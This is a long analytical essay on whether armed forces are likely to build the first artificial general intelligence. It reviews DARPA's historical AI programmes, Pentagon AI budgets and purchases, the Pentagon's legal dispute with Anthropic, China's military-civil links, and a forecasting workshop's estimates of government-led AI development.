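Japan's civilian Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project, so the project is a useful check on whether these results mean that armed forces are bad at developing AI. It began in 1982, lasted about ten years and cost several hundred million dollars. Its researchers hoped to build computers with many processors that would reason by logic, draw on large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language. DARPA used the threat of Japanese success to win money from Congress.

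Japan's Fifth Generation researchers built working parallel machines, but not the intelligent computers Washington had feared. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japan's computing infrastructure. They also find that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the same decade, which they attribute only partly to Strategic Computing. *ARPA and SCI* says that most Western assessments treat the Fifth Generation as a failure, or at least a poor return on the money.

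A civilian ministry and a defence agency set similar goals at almost the same time, and both missed them. Both expected intelligence to come from giving fast computers enough explicit knowledge and rules. Private companies took the same approach, including Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which retreated to narrower businesses after the market for general expert systems disappointed them. Military control is therefore unlikely to explain the main failure, though it may explain some smaller ones, such as the vehicle's demonstration schedule.

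Two programmes are a very small sample, and they differed in more than who ran them. DARPA was also an unusual military agency. It paid universities and companies to do the work, published much of it, and hoped that commercial products would follow. In Roland and Shiman's account, it cared little whether a technology was military or civilian. Strategic Computing is therefore better evidence about open, defence-funded research than about the closed, guarded project that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

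### Blueprints for a general mind

The Army returned to driverless vehicles in the 1990s with a series of programmes called Demo I, II and III. Demo III used 4D/RCS, an architecture, or overall design, for a control system. James Albus and his colleagues developed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the civilian Department of Commerce, working with the Army Research Laboratory and the German defence ministry. Albus had begun with a model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, and first used his ideas to control robot arms.

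*Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development* (Albus and Barbera, 2006) describes a hierarchy of units that each do four jobs. Sensory processing turns raw signals into information about objects and events. World modelling keeps an internal picture of the surroundings and predicts the results of actions the vehicle could take. Value judgement weighs the drawbacks and benefits of those results. Behaviour generation then chooses a plan and passes orders to the units below.

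Suppose a commander sends a vehicle to watch a bridge. A unit near the top compares routes on a coarse map and chooses one that stays behind a ridge. It passes the first stretch to a lower unit, which uses a finer map of the nearby ground to plan a path around a ditch. Units at the bottom turn the path into steering and braking, which they correct many times a second. If the ditch turns out to be impassable, the lower units send that information up and the upper unit plans again. The upper units plan ahead and can set new goals, while the bottom units mostly react.

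Because every layer uses the same four processes, engineers can in principle keep adding layers that plan further ahead and in more abstract terms. This is why Albus saw the design as a route to much greater intelligence. Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff wrote that it was meant to support any level of intelligent behaviour, "up to and including human levels of performance". In *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), Albus called the design's theoretical basis sound and thought it could support much higher performance than it had so far reached.

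The Army's requirements were more modest. *4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997) described the first version's aim as "intelligent supervised-autonomy" for ground vehicles, meaning that a person would still oversee them. In tests in 2002 and 2003, NIST and the Army showed that the Demo III driving technology had reached technology readiness level 6, the stage at which a prototype works in realistic conditions. The contractor Robotic Technology Inc. says that the US government invested more than $125 million in 4D/RCS over 30 years. The company helped write the architecture's full specification, so it has a reason to stress the size of the investment.

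The weakness of this route to human-level intelligence is that Albus's design requires each unit to have a model of the world but leaves engineers to work out how to build a good one. They can model a road by measuring its slopes and obstacles, but in 2002 nobody knew how to model a conversation or a legal dispute. Adding another layer on top doesn't help if that layer has nothing reliable to reason about.

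Other defence researchers had the same difficulty. In the mid-2000s DARPA's Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme funded designs for software modelled on the human brain. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reported that the work might lead to a public contest between rival designs for brainlike systems, but DARPA never held one.

A decade later, Paul Yaworsky of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed another hierarchy in *A Model for General Intelligence*, intended to connect the low-level tasks that AI did well with the abstract thinking that it did badly. The Next Web covered the paper under the headline *The US Air Force is working on general artificial intelligence* (2018), but explained in the article that the paper contained no algorithms for general AI. Yaworsky wrote that intelligence was not understood well enough to model it adequately in hardware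 or software, and that this made predictions about AI almost impossible to get right.

Mind Matters' *Can the Air Force Create Thinking Planes?* asked Eric Holloway, an Air Force captain, what would come of the work. He expected a mixture of expert systems and machine learning that would still depend on people for the difficult parts. Holloway thinks no computer can have real intentions, so he would have been sceptical of any such project. Still, neither article mentions a budget, a team or a schedule. The paper shows that one researcher in a military laboratory was thinking about AGI, but it is weak evidence that the Air Force was trying to build one.

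### Contests, assistants and the people who left

DARPA had much more influence when it set a narrow problem and let others solve it. In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA responded with the Grand Challenges, cash-prize races for driverless vehicles.

DARPA held its first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The course was about 140 miles long and the prize was $1 million. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford University team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. For the Urban Challenge of November 2007, DARPA built a mock town on a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.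 Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

Some of the knowledge came from Strategic Computing. While Martin Marietta prepared its demonstrations, DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to put computers and cameras in a van called Navlab, so that researchers could try riskier ideas at low speed. The university kept developing such vehicles after DARPA cancelled the Army's. Navlab-II, a converted military truck, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway with the help of neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the original van, later led Carnegie Mellon's teams in the Grand Challenges.

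The Stanford car's laser scanners could identify safe ground only a short distance ahead. The software used that ground as an example of a drivable surface, then searched the camera image for similar ground further away. When the light or the colour of the track changed, it learned again from new examples. This was an advance on the methods used at Martin Marietta, where programmers had needed to anticipate such changes themselves.

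Google then hired Thrun, Carnegie Mellon's Chris Urmson and other veterans of the races, and in 2009 started the self-driving project that became Waymo. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. *ARPA and SCI* argues that Waymo would probably not exist without the Grand Challenge, and that the mixed success of the 1980s vehicles may have encouraged DARPA to hold it. The first claim is well supported, because the same people worked on both the races and Google's project, but the second is more of a guess. The Army fell far short of the target Congress had set for 2015.

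In 2003 DARPA began a programme to develop digital assistants, called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). Its largest project was CALO ("Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes"). The research institute SRI International led the project, with hundreds of researchers from universities and companies. Press accounts usually put its cost at about $150 million over five years. The researchers wanted an office assistant that could sort email, prepare for meetings, arrange schedules and improve at these tasks with experience.

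The Army adopted one of CALO's tools, which learned a routine from a user's demonstration, for its command-post software. CALO's best-known spin-off was Siri, a company SRI founded in 2007. Siri released its assistant as an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company later that year and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in 2011. The original app handled requests in a few areas, such as restaurants, cinema tickets and taxis. This was a narrower range than CALO was meant to cover, which made the app easier to turn into a product.

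None of these programmes produced general intelligence, but they did produce useful parts. Their largest long-term effect was probably on people. Kahn had wanted this from the start, as he saw Strategic Computing partly as a way to train and equip a new generation of computer researchers. DARPA's methods also made it likely that companies would benefit. The Grand Challenge teams decided how to build their vehicles and kept them afterwards, so the races would not have counted as a military project even if the winning car had been an AGI. DARPA used prizes again in its Robotics Challenge, for disaster-response robots. For a military project to produce the first AGI, a defence ministry would have to keep both the system and enough of the staff to finish it.

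### Were they simply too early?

People who expect a military project to produce the first artificial general intelligence can reply that these programmes failed because computers were too slow and data too scarce. A project that started now would have neither problem, so the failures of the 1980s would be weak evidence about its chances.

Limited computing power held some of this work back. Martin Marietta's vehicle ran on boards built around the Intel 80286, a processor for early personal computers, and at least one of its better road-following programs was too slow to use. Roland and Shiman find that extra computing power made a significant difference to speech recognition and language understanding. Speech researchers also relied on statistics from recorded examples. Their programs could guess whether a speaker meant "right" or "write" from how often each word had followed the previous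 one. More recordings improved these guesses, but wouldn't have improved a rule that an expert had written by hand.

Slow computers were only part of the problem. Roland and Shiman judge that computer vision benefited least from the huge increase in computing power during the initiative, because researchers lacked programs that could interpret the images. *ARPA and SCI* makes the same point about expert systems. Engineers eventually built computers as fast as DARPA had wanted, and then far faster ones, but nobody could turn a rule-based system into a general intelligence by running it on them. The review concludes that AI lacked both the computing power and the methods that could have used it.

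Neural networks now improve with more data and computing power across a very wide range of tasks, and the old defence programmes had no comparable method. Those programmes therefore provide little evidence that a large military project would get stuck for the same technical reasons. They were also tiny compared with a crash programme.

These early projects still show how defence agencies choose their methods. DARPA employed capable people and consulted the leading researchers of the day, and together they agreed on a plan that centred on expert systems and almost excluded neural networks. A crash programme would have to make a similar choice, and might put hundreds of billions of dollars behind today's favourite design. If that design lacked something essential, such as a way to form lasting memories, the money might buy only a larger version of the same system. Companies could make the same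 mistake, but several competing companies are less likely to all make it at once.

Better chips also wouldn't stop directors from leaving after two years or protect a research budget when a president prefers missile defence. A modern project might avoid these problems if the government gave it the priority that it gave the Manhattan Project but never gave Strategic Computing.

Even if the reply is entirely right, it only removes evidence against the forecast, without supplying a case in which a defence agency built the most general AI of its time and kept it. In 1983 DARPA could at least steer American AI research, because it paid for so much of it. A defence agency starting now would have to catch up with companies that already employ many of the people it needs.

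## Who builds the most capable AI today, and what do armed forces do with it?

Companies train all the best-known frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The leading American ones are OpenAI's GPT models (the basis of ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. No armed force has publicly claimed to have trained a comparable model. The US military has bought access to all four, but since March 2026 it has been trying to remove Claude from its systems.

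### Who pays for the models?

Frontier models need data centres full of specialised chips. The four largest data-centre operators are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending (what they pay for long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers). Their plans for 2026 have risen since Chan put them at $650 billion. The total was $720–745 billion by July and $720–740 billion in October. The drop came from Microsoft, which cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

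Most of this money comes from the companies' existing businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and cloud computing. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish site Hisse.net, the four invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion. That left about $1 billion, compared with $144.3 billion a year earlier. With so little left over, they are borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months.

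OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and rely more on outside investors. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. SpaceX, which listed in June, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*.

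Investors may not keep paying at this rate. Finance.ua reports that the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, and that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash in the quarter than they took in. If investors withdrew, governments would be in a stronger position relative to the companies. In late 2026, however, nearly all the computing behind frontier models was still paid for with private money.

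### How does the Pentagon's money compare?

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense. That is about twice the four companies' planned capital spending, but very little of the request is for AI.

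| Spending | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Company plan for 2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Company plan for 2026 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Company plan for 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Company plan for 2026 |
| **The four companies together** | **$720–740 billion** | **Over $515 billion already spent by the end of September** |
| Pentagon, everything | $1,450 billion | Request for fiscal 2027 |
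| Pentagon, equipment and research | $756.8 billion | Part of that request |
| Pentagon, AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | Part of that request |

A defence budget and a company's capital spending measure different things. The Pentagon's total includes soldiers' wages, medical care, fuel and repairs to barracks. Capital spending is an imprecise measure of what companies spend on AI. It leaves out wages and electricity bills, but includes data centres that also run other businesses' websites and software, and some assets unrelated to AI.

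The nearest military equivalent to capital spending is the budget for equipment and research. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts this at $756.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides it into $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development and testing. By this measure, the Pentagon and the four companies are almost level. The comparison is rough because the research money pays for salaries as well as equipment, and the Pentagon has to buy much besides computers, including 34 ships for $65.8 billion.

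The Pentagon's budget slides give no separate total for AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders with sensors and weapons. That includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports $29.5 billion for secure data centres, AI supercomputers and chips under an "AI Arsenal initiative". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a single budget line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Adding these sums together would probably count some of the money twice.

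Even the largest of them, $58.5 billion, is about 8% of what the four companies planned to spend on capital in 2026. At their third-quarter rate, the companies would spend that much in less than four weeks. Anthropic raised more than $58.5 billion in one share sale.

The Pentagon's spending on AI is growing fast, though. Its fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, of which only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The rest covered drones, other unmanned vehicles and supporting software. The categories have since changed, so the growth is hard to measure exactly, but a request for tens of billions of dollars for AI computers is new. If the Pentagon got the whole $29.5 billion in a single year, it would be investing about a fifth as much as Meta, the lowest spender of the four.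 That could still pay for a serious AI computing programme.

Whether it gets the money depends on Congress. The Pentagon split its request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary funding, which Congress sets in annual spending bills, and $350 billion of "mandatory" funding, which needs separate legislation. Defence Blog reports that the whole $4.2 billion line depends on the mandatory part, and that the programme received nothing in the previous two years.

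In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee called for steady increases in defence funding because it thought "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve its priorities. The committee was discussing munitions, ships and other defence needs, but its objection applies especially to AI. A frontier project has to buy new chips and train new models every year or two, so a single large payment would soon leave it with outdated hardware.

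### What has the Pentagon bought?

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI reached agreements worth up to the same amount that summer. All four companies already sold general-purpose models and were training new ones for commercial customers. The Pentagon paid them to adapt this technology to military work. These were purchases rather than military projects, because the Pentagon could choose the tasks but had no say over whether the companies trained the underlying models.

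Next, the Pentagon gave its staff access to commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil, a website it launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The site started with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified information.

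Most of the work is ordinary office work. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned travel forms. Officials promised "a familiar commercial experience". They also told Vincent that they wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, which is a typical worry for a large customer. The Pentagon's remedy is to have several companies compete for its business.

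In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks as well. Models there can work with secret intelligence and war plans, so this goes further than relabeling a public chatbot for military use. The agreements may also give the military something close to its own copy of the models, but the companies kept control of development.

The armed forces have also used these models in combat operations. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, says the US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Neither account explains what the models did. Evidently, armed forces can find a frontier model useful in war even if they didn't build it.

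### How much control does a customer have?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far a military customer can dictate to its supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks broke down in February 2026, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". Freedom Bunker notes that the government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation let the Pentagon stop using Claude and bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

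Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the majority's reasoning. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. It also held that this law, unlike the one in the San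 Francisco case, did not require malicious intent.

Another part of the ruling concerns who controls the model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm finds this worrying because the same reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. The ruling is relevant to the builder claim because the military was relying on a system whose training another organisation controlled, and regarded that dependence as a danger.

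The case was still open in late November. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

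Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk. When asked whether the military was using Claude, he said it was not using it for war or supply-chain work. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader limits than the company's two objections.

The dispute shows that the Pentagon can put a lot of pressure on a company. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, although no court has confirmed the figure. In a brief to the appeals court, 17 former national security officials argued that the ruling would discourage other developers from limiting how customers use their models, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, the military will gain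 influence over companies' terms of sale.

But the Pentagon did not gain control over what Anthropic builds. The company kept developing models and made its record share sale less than two months after losing the appeal. A developer dependent on military money could not easily have done that. The former officials also noted that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws in software. Michael himself had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. The Pentagon would have had less reason to want Mythos if it had a comparable model of its own.

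### Do the new "Super Intelligence" bodies change this?

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, founded in 2021, the Super Intelligence Office. The new name sounds like strong support for the builder claim. Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

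The new name still refers to AI in general, not to superintelligence in the usual sense. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The Navy has since applied the term to a narrow design problem. It asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging equipment inside a new submarine, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports.

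The renaming did not change the office's work and involved no new development project or product purchase. The office supports the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, and the War Data Platform, for which the consultancy Accenture won an $821 million order in July. It also plans to add more models to GenAI.mil.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has more senior members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

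Its known powers are modest. It coordinates federal policy and consults companies and the public. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will also consider how the government could use its existing legal authority to respond better to AI-related hacks and other incidents. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not work as a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration is not presenting it as a regulator.

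None of these descriptions gives the Force the power to start or stop a company's training run or take possession of a model. The Force could recommend such powers in its report, but that would be a change of direction for the administration. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that only days before, Vance had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Having an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy does make a later security project easier to organise, but in late 2026 the Force was still an advisory and coordinating body.

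### Does any defence body train a frontier model itself?

There is no public evidence that a military is developing its own frontier model. The AI Arsenal initiative comes closest, because it would give the Pentagon the computers a developer needs. An official described it as an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure", according to Edwards. The same computers can train a new model or run one that a company has already trained. If the Pentagon used them to run Gemini and ChatGPT, it would own the hardware but still get its models from companies.

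To turn the initiative into a military AGI project, the Pentagon would also have to decide to build a model, obtain training data and hire a research team. Hiring could be the hardest part. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's AI office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff since the start of Trump's second term. The Pentagon could instead hire a company to train a model on government computers, and that could still count as a military project.

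Any of three developments would be good evidence that such a project had begun: a contract to train a new general-purpose model from scratch, large-scale hiring of researchers who know how to do it, or a budget line for training instead of infrastructure. A secret project might show none of these, but the Pentagon's visible behaviour fits that of an organisation without a frontier model. It has added rival companies' chatbots one after another, fought in court over the terms of one of them, and asked for money to build computers it does not yet have.

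### Is the line between company and army thinner in China?

In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train the leading models, so neither country's most capable known models come from its armed forces.

China's army, the People's Liberation Army, can get such models without directing or even paying for their development. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and adapt them. In 2024 a group that included researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions built on Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had released. Military use of a released model does not make its developer a military project, whether that developer is Meta or DeepSeek.

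Chinese companies have less legal protection from the state than American ones. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company publicly refusing the army's terms, suing the defence ministry and winning one of two cases, as Anthropic did in the United States. The Chinese government would also face fewer obstacles than the American government if it tried to take over a laboratory's next training run.

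Chinese companies started developing their leading models for their own reasons. The Chinese government could take control of this work but may not have done so, and there is no good public evidence that the army decides when the companies train models or stop. The army has access to the finished models, so it is a user of them.

American officials worry about the connection. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes new federal restrictions on DeepSeek as a sign that the government is relying more on its supply-chain powers. The government has now used such powers against both a Chinese developer and an American one. The restrictions show that it distrusts DeepSeek, but they provide little evidence about who directs the company's research.

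The evidence about China is also thinner than the evidence about the United States. The Pentagon's relations with AI companies are documented in budget requests, press releases and court rulings. A similar arrangement in China might leave no public record, particularly if an official privately instructed a company that could not realistically refuse. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the US military is a customer for frontier AI. China's army probably is too, but that is less certain.

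## How likely is a military project to be first, by past record and by forecast?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked eleven people how likely the US government was to build frontier AI itself instead of buying it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports an average answer of 34%. If the government did build it first, they gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control the project. Multiplying the two gives about 16% for a military project. That figure assumes the system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and it is for a milestone other than full AGI.

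### What the workshop asked

The milestone was AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. An experiment could in principle settle whether a system qualified. Some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, and others for one week with the new system. Judges would compare the quality of the results without knowing which teams had used the new system. If nobody ran the experiment, a panel of experts would decide.

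The organisers chose AIR-10 because they thought most definitions of advanced AI were too vague to forecast. AIR-10 would probably arrive before full AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and still lack some other human ability. One participant thought AIR-10 would attract so little attention that companies would pass it before the government noticed. The government might then still take over in time to reach full AGI first, so 34% could be too low for AGI. But the company would already have a tool that made its research ten times faster, which would leave officials little time to act.

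The organisers drew up a list of 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at the Department of Defense, the CIA, an intelligence research agency, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies. The organisers wanted both groups because skilled forecasters tend to beat subject experts at predicting events up to a year ahead, but few know how the US government makes decisions.

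The three-hour workshop took place online. After some training in estimating probabilities, each participant wrote down a forecast and reasons without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then revealed all the answers under pseudonyms, showed the group data on past inventions and led a discussion. Participants could change their forecasts at any point and did not have to agree with each other. The organisers averaged the final forecasts.

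The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%. The experts may have known more about what the government could do, or their careers may have led them to overrate it. For each forecast, participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%.

The discussion changed few participants' forecasts by much. Their first answers accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. Eight of the eleven said the data on past inventions had led them to raise their forecasts, mostly by small amounts.

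Three participants expected national security concerns to push the government into a project, especially if China caught up with the United States. But participants gave more reasons to doubt this. Four thought officials would rather support private companies, because officials believe in free markets or lack expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might come within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government. Three expected the government to acquire a system only after a company had built it, and one doubted that the government would spend enough to compete.

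### Five ways it could happen

The participants also divided the 34% among five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form of project | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% | It wouldn't have to pick one company, and might need little public money | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company signs a contract voluntarily | 9% | The company would gain funding and some legal protection | Congress may be slow to provide the money |
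| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in chips and staff |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for fast action | The public and lobbyists would probably oppose it |
| The government legally compels a company to build the system | 3% | It used similar powers over industry during the Covid pandemic | Companies are already trying to build it |

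The first two rows make up about two-thirds of the total. In both, private companies could do most of the work and would probably have agreed to it. The first row may lead partly because its definition is broad, covering any project with two or more laboratories, public or private. The takeover that would let a government inherit a company's chips and staff gets only 4%. One difficulty is that officials would have to act before they had seen the finished system, and two participants thought they were more likely to act afterwards.

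The experts gave a 53% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government project, and the forecasters gave 40%. Four participants reasoned that the government would want the project mainly for national security and would therefore give it to a security agency. Three pointed to the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support.

The case for a civilian agency was that the Energy Department has more supercomputers than the Defense Department and more experience running laboratories with private partners. A military project might also have to exclude foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the leading companies' staff. Another participant expected the first system to be civilian and the Defense Department to adapt it later.

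### What the past record suggests

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases like the one they want to predict. If governments led half of similar past projects, 50% is a reasonable first guess. The organisers collected 35 American innovations, sorted them into five classes and counted how many in each came from a project that the government both directed and acquired.

| Reference class | What belongs in it | Government-led |
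|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions that spread through the whole economy and find many uses | 40% |
| Ambitious science | Technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP while they lasted | 78% |
| Past AI | Historically significant American AI models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

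AIR-10 would fit all five descriptions, so the answer depends heavily on which one a forecaster thinks matters most. A forecaster would start at 23% if they see it as the next in a long line of AI models, but at 78% if they see it as a very expensive national effort.

Megaprojects look like the weakest guide of the five. Governments led most of them partly because few others could afford them. The four largest data-centre operators now plan to spend more than 2% of US GDP in a single year, over 20 times the threshold for a megaproject. Since companies can fund AI on this scale, its cost is no longer a reason to expect a government to lead it. Past AI development is a closer match because many of the same companies are still doing the work. However, most earlier models were cheap and had little military value, so governments had less reason to build them.

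*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also describes a calculator that combines the classes. It estimates how much each characteristic, such as high cost, raised or lowered the chance of government leadership in the past, then predicts that chance for a technology with all five characteristics. With equal weights, it predicts 59% (90% range 21% to 88%). A plain average of the five shares is 52%.

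These figures are shaky because the sample is small and the classes overlap. There are only 35 cases across five classes, and in a class of nine, changing the verdict on one invention would move the share by 11 percentage points. The atomic bomb fits the descriptions of ambitious science, dual-use technologies and megaprojects, so that one case can raise several shares at once.

The organisers also left out inventions developed wholly or partly outside the United States. This removed the steam engine, the railway and the car from the general-purpose technologies. Private inventors and companies did most of the work on these, so leaving them out probably raised the government's share. The same rule removed chlorine gas and the Human Genome Project from the dual-use class, which probably lowered the government's share of that class. One participant added that the government had led fewer such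 projects since the Cold War, which makes the older cases less relevant. The list contains no example of the government nationalising a project midway.

The Manhattan Project has probably influenced this debate more than any other case, and some writers think that is a mistake. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze objects more specifically in a newspaper column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). He describes the bomb as a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research budgets were moving from government to business, and is run by executives rather than soldiers or officials. If he is right, the older military projects took place under economic conditions that no longer hold.

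### Did armies create most general-purpose technologies?

The best-known argument for giving armed forces more credit comes from the economist Vernon Ruttan. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) presents military purchasing as a major source of new technology across American industry. In a related paper, he reviews aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industry, and concludes that each would have developed much later without military support.

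Armed forces can support an invention by buying early versions that are too expensive for anyone else, which gives the makers the money and experience to produce cheaper ones. The US Air Force, for example, was a large early customer for integrated circuits, which it needed for its Minuteman missiles. But engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor had invented the circuits, and the armed forces did not direct that work, so it would not count as a military project. Ruttan can therefore be right about military support even though the government led only 40% of the general-purpose technologies in the workshop's data.

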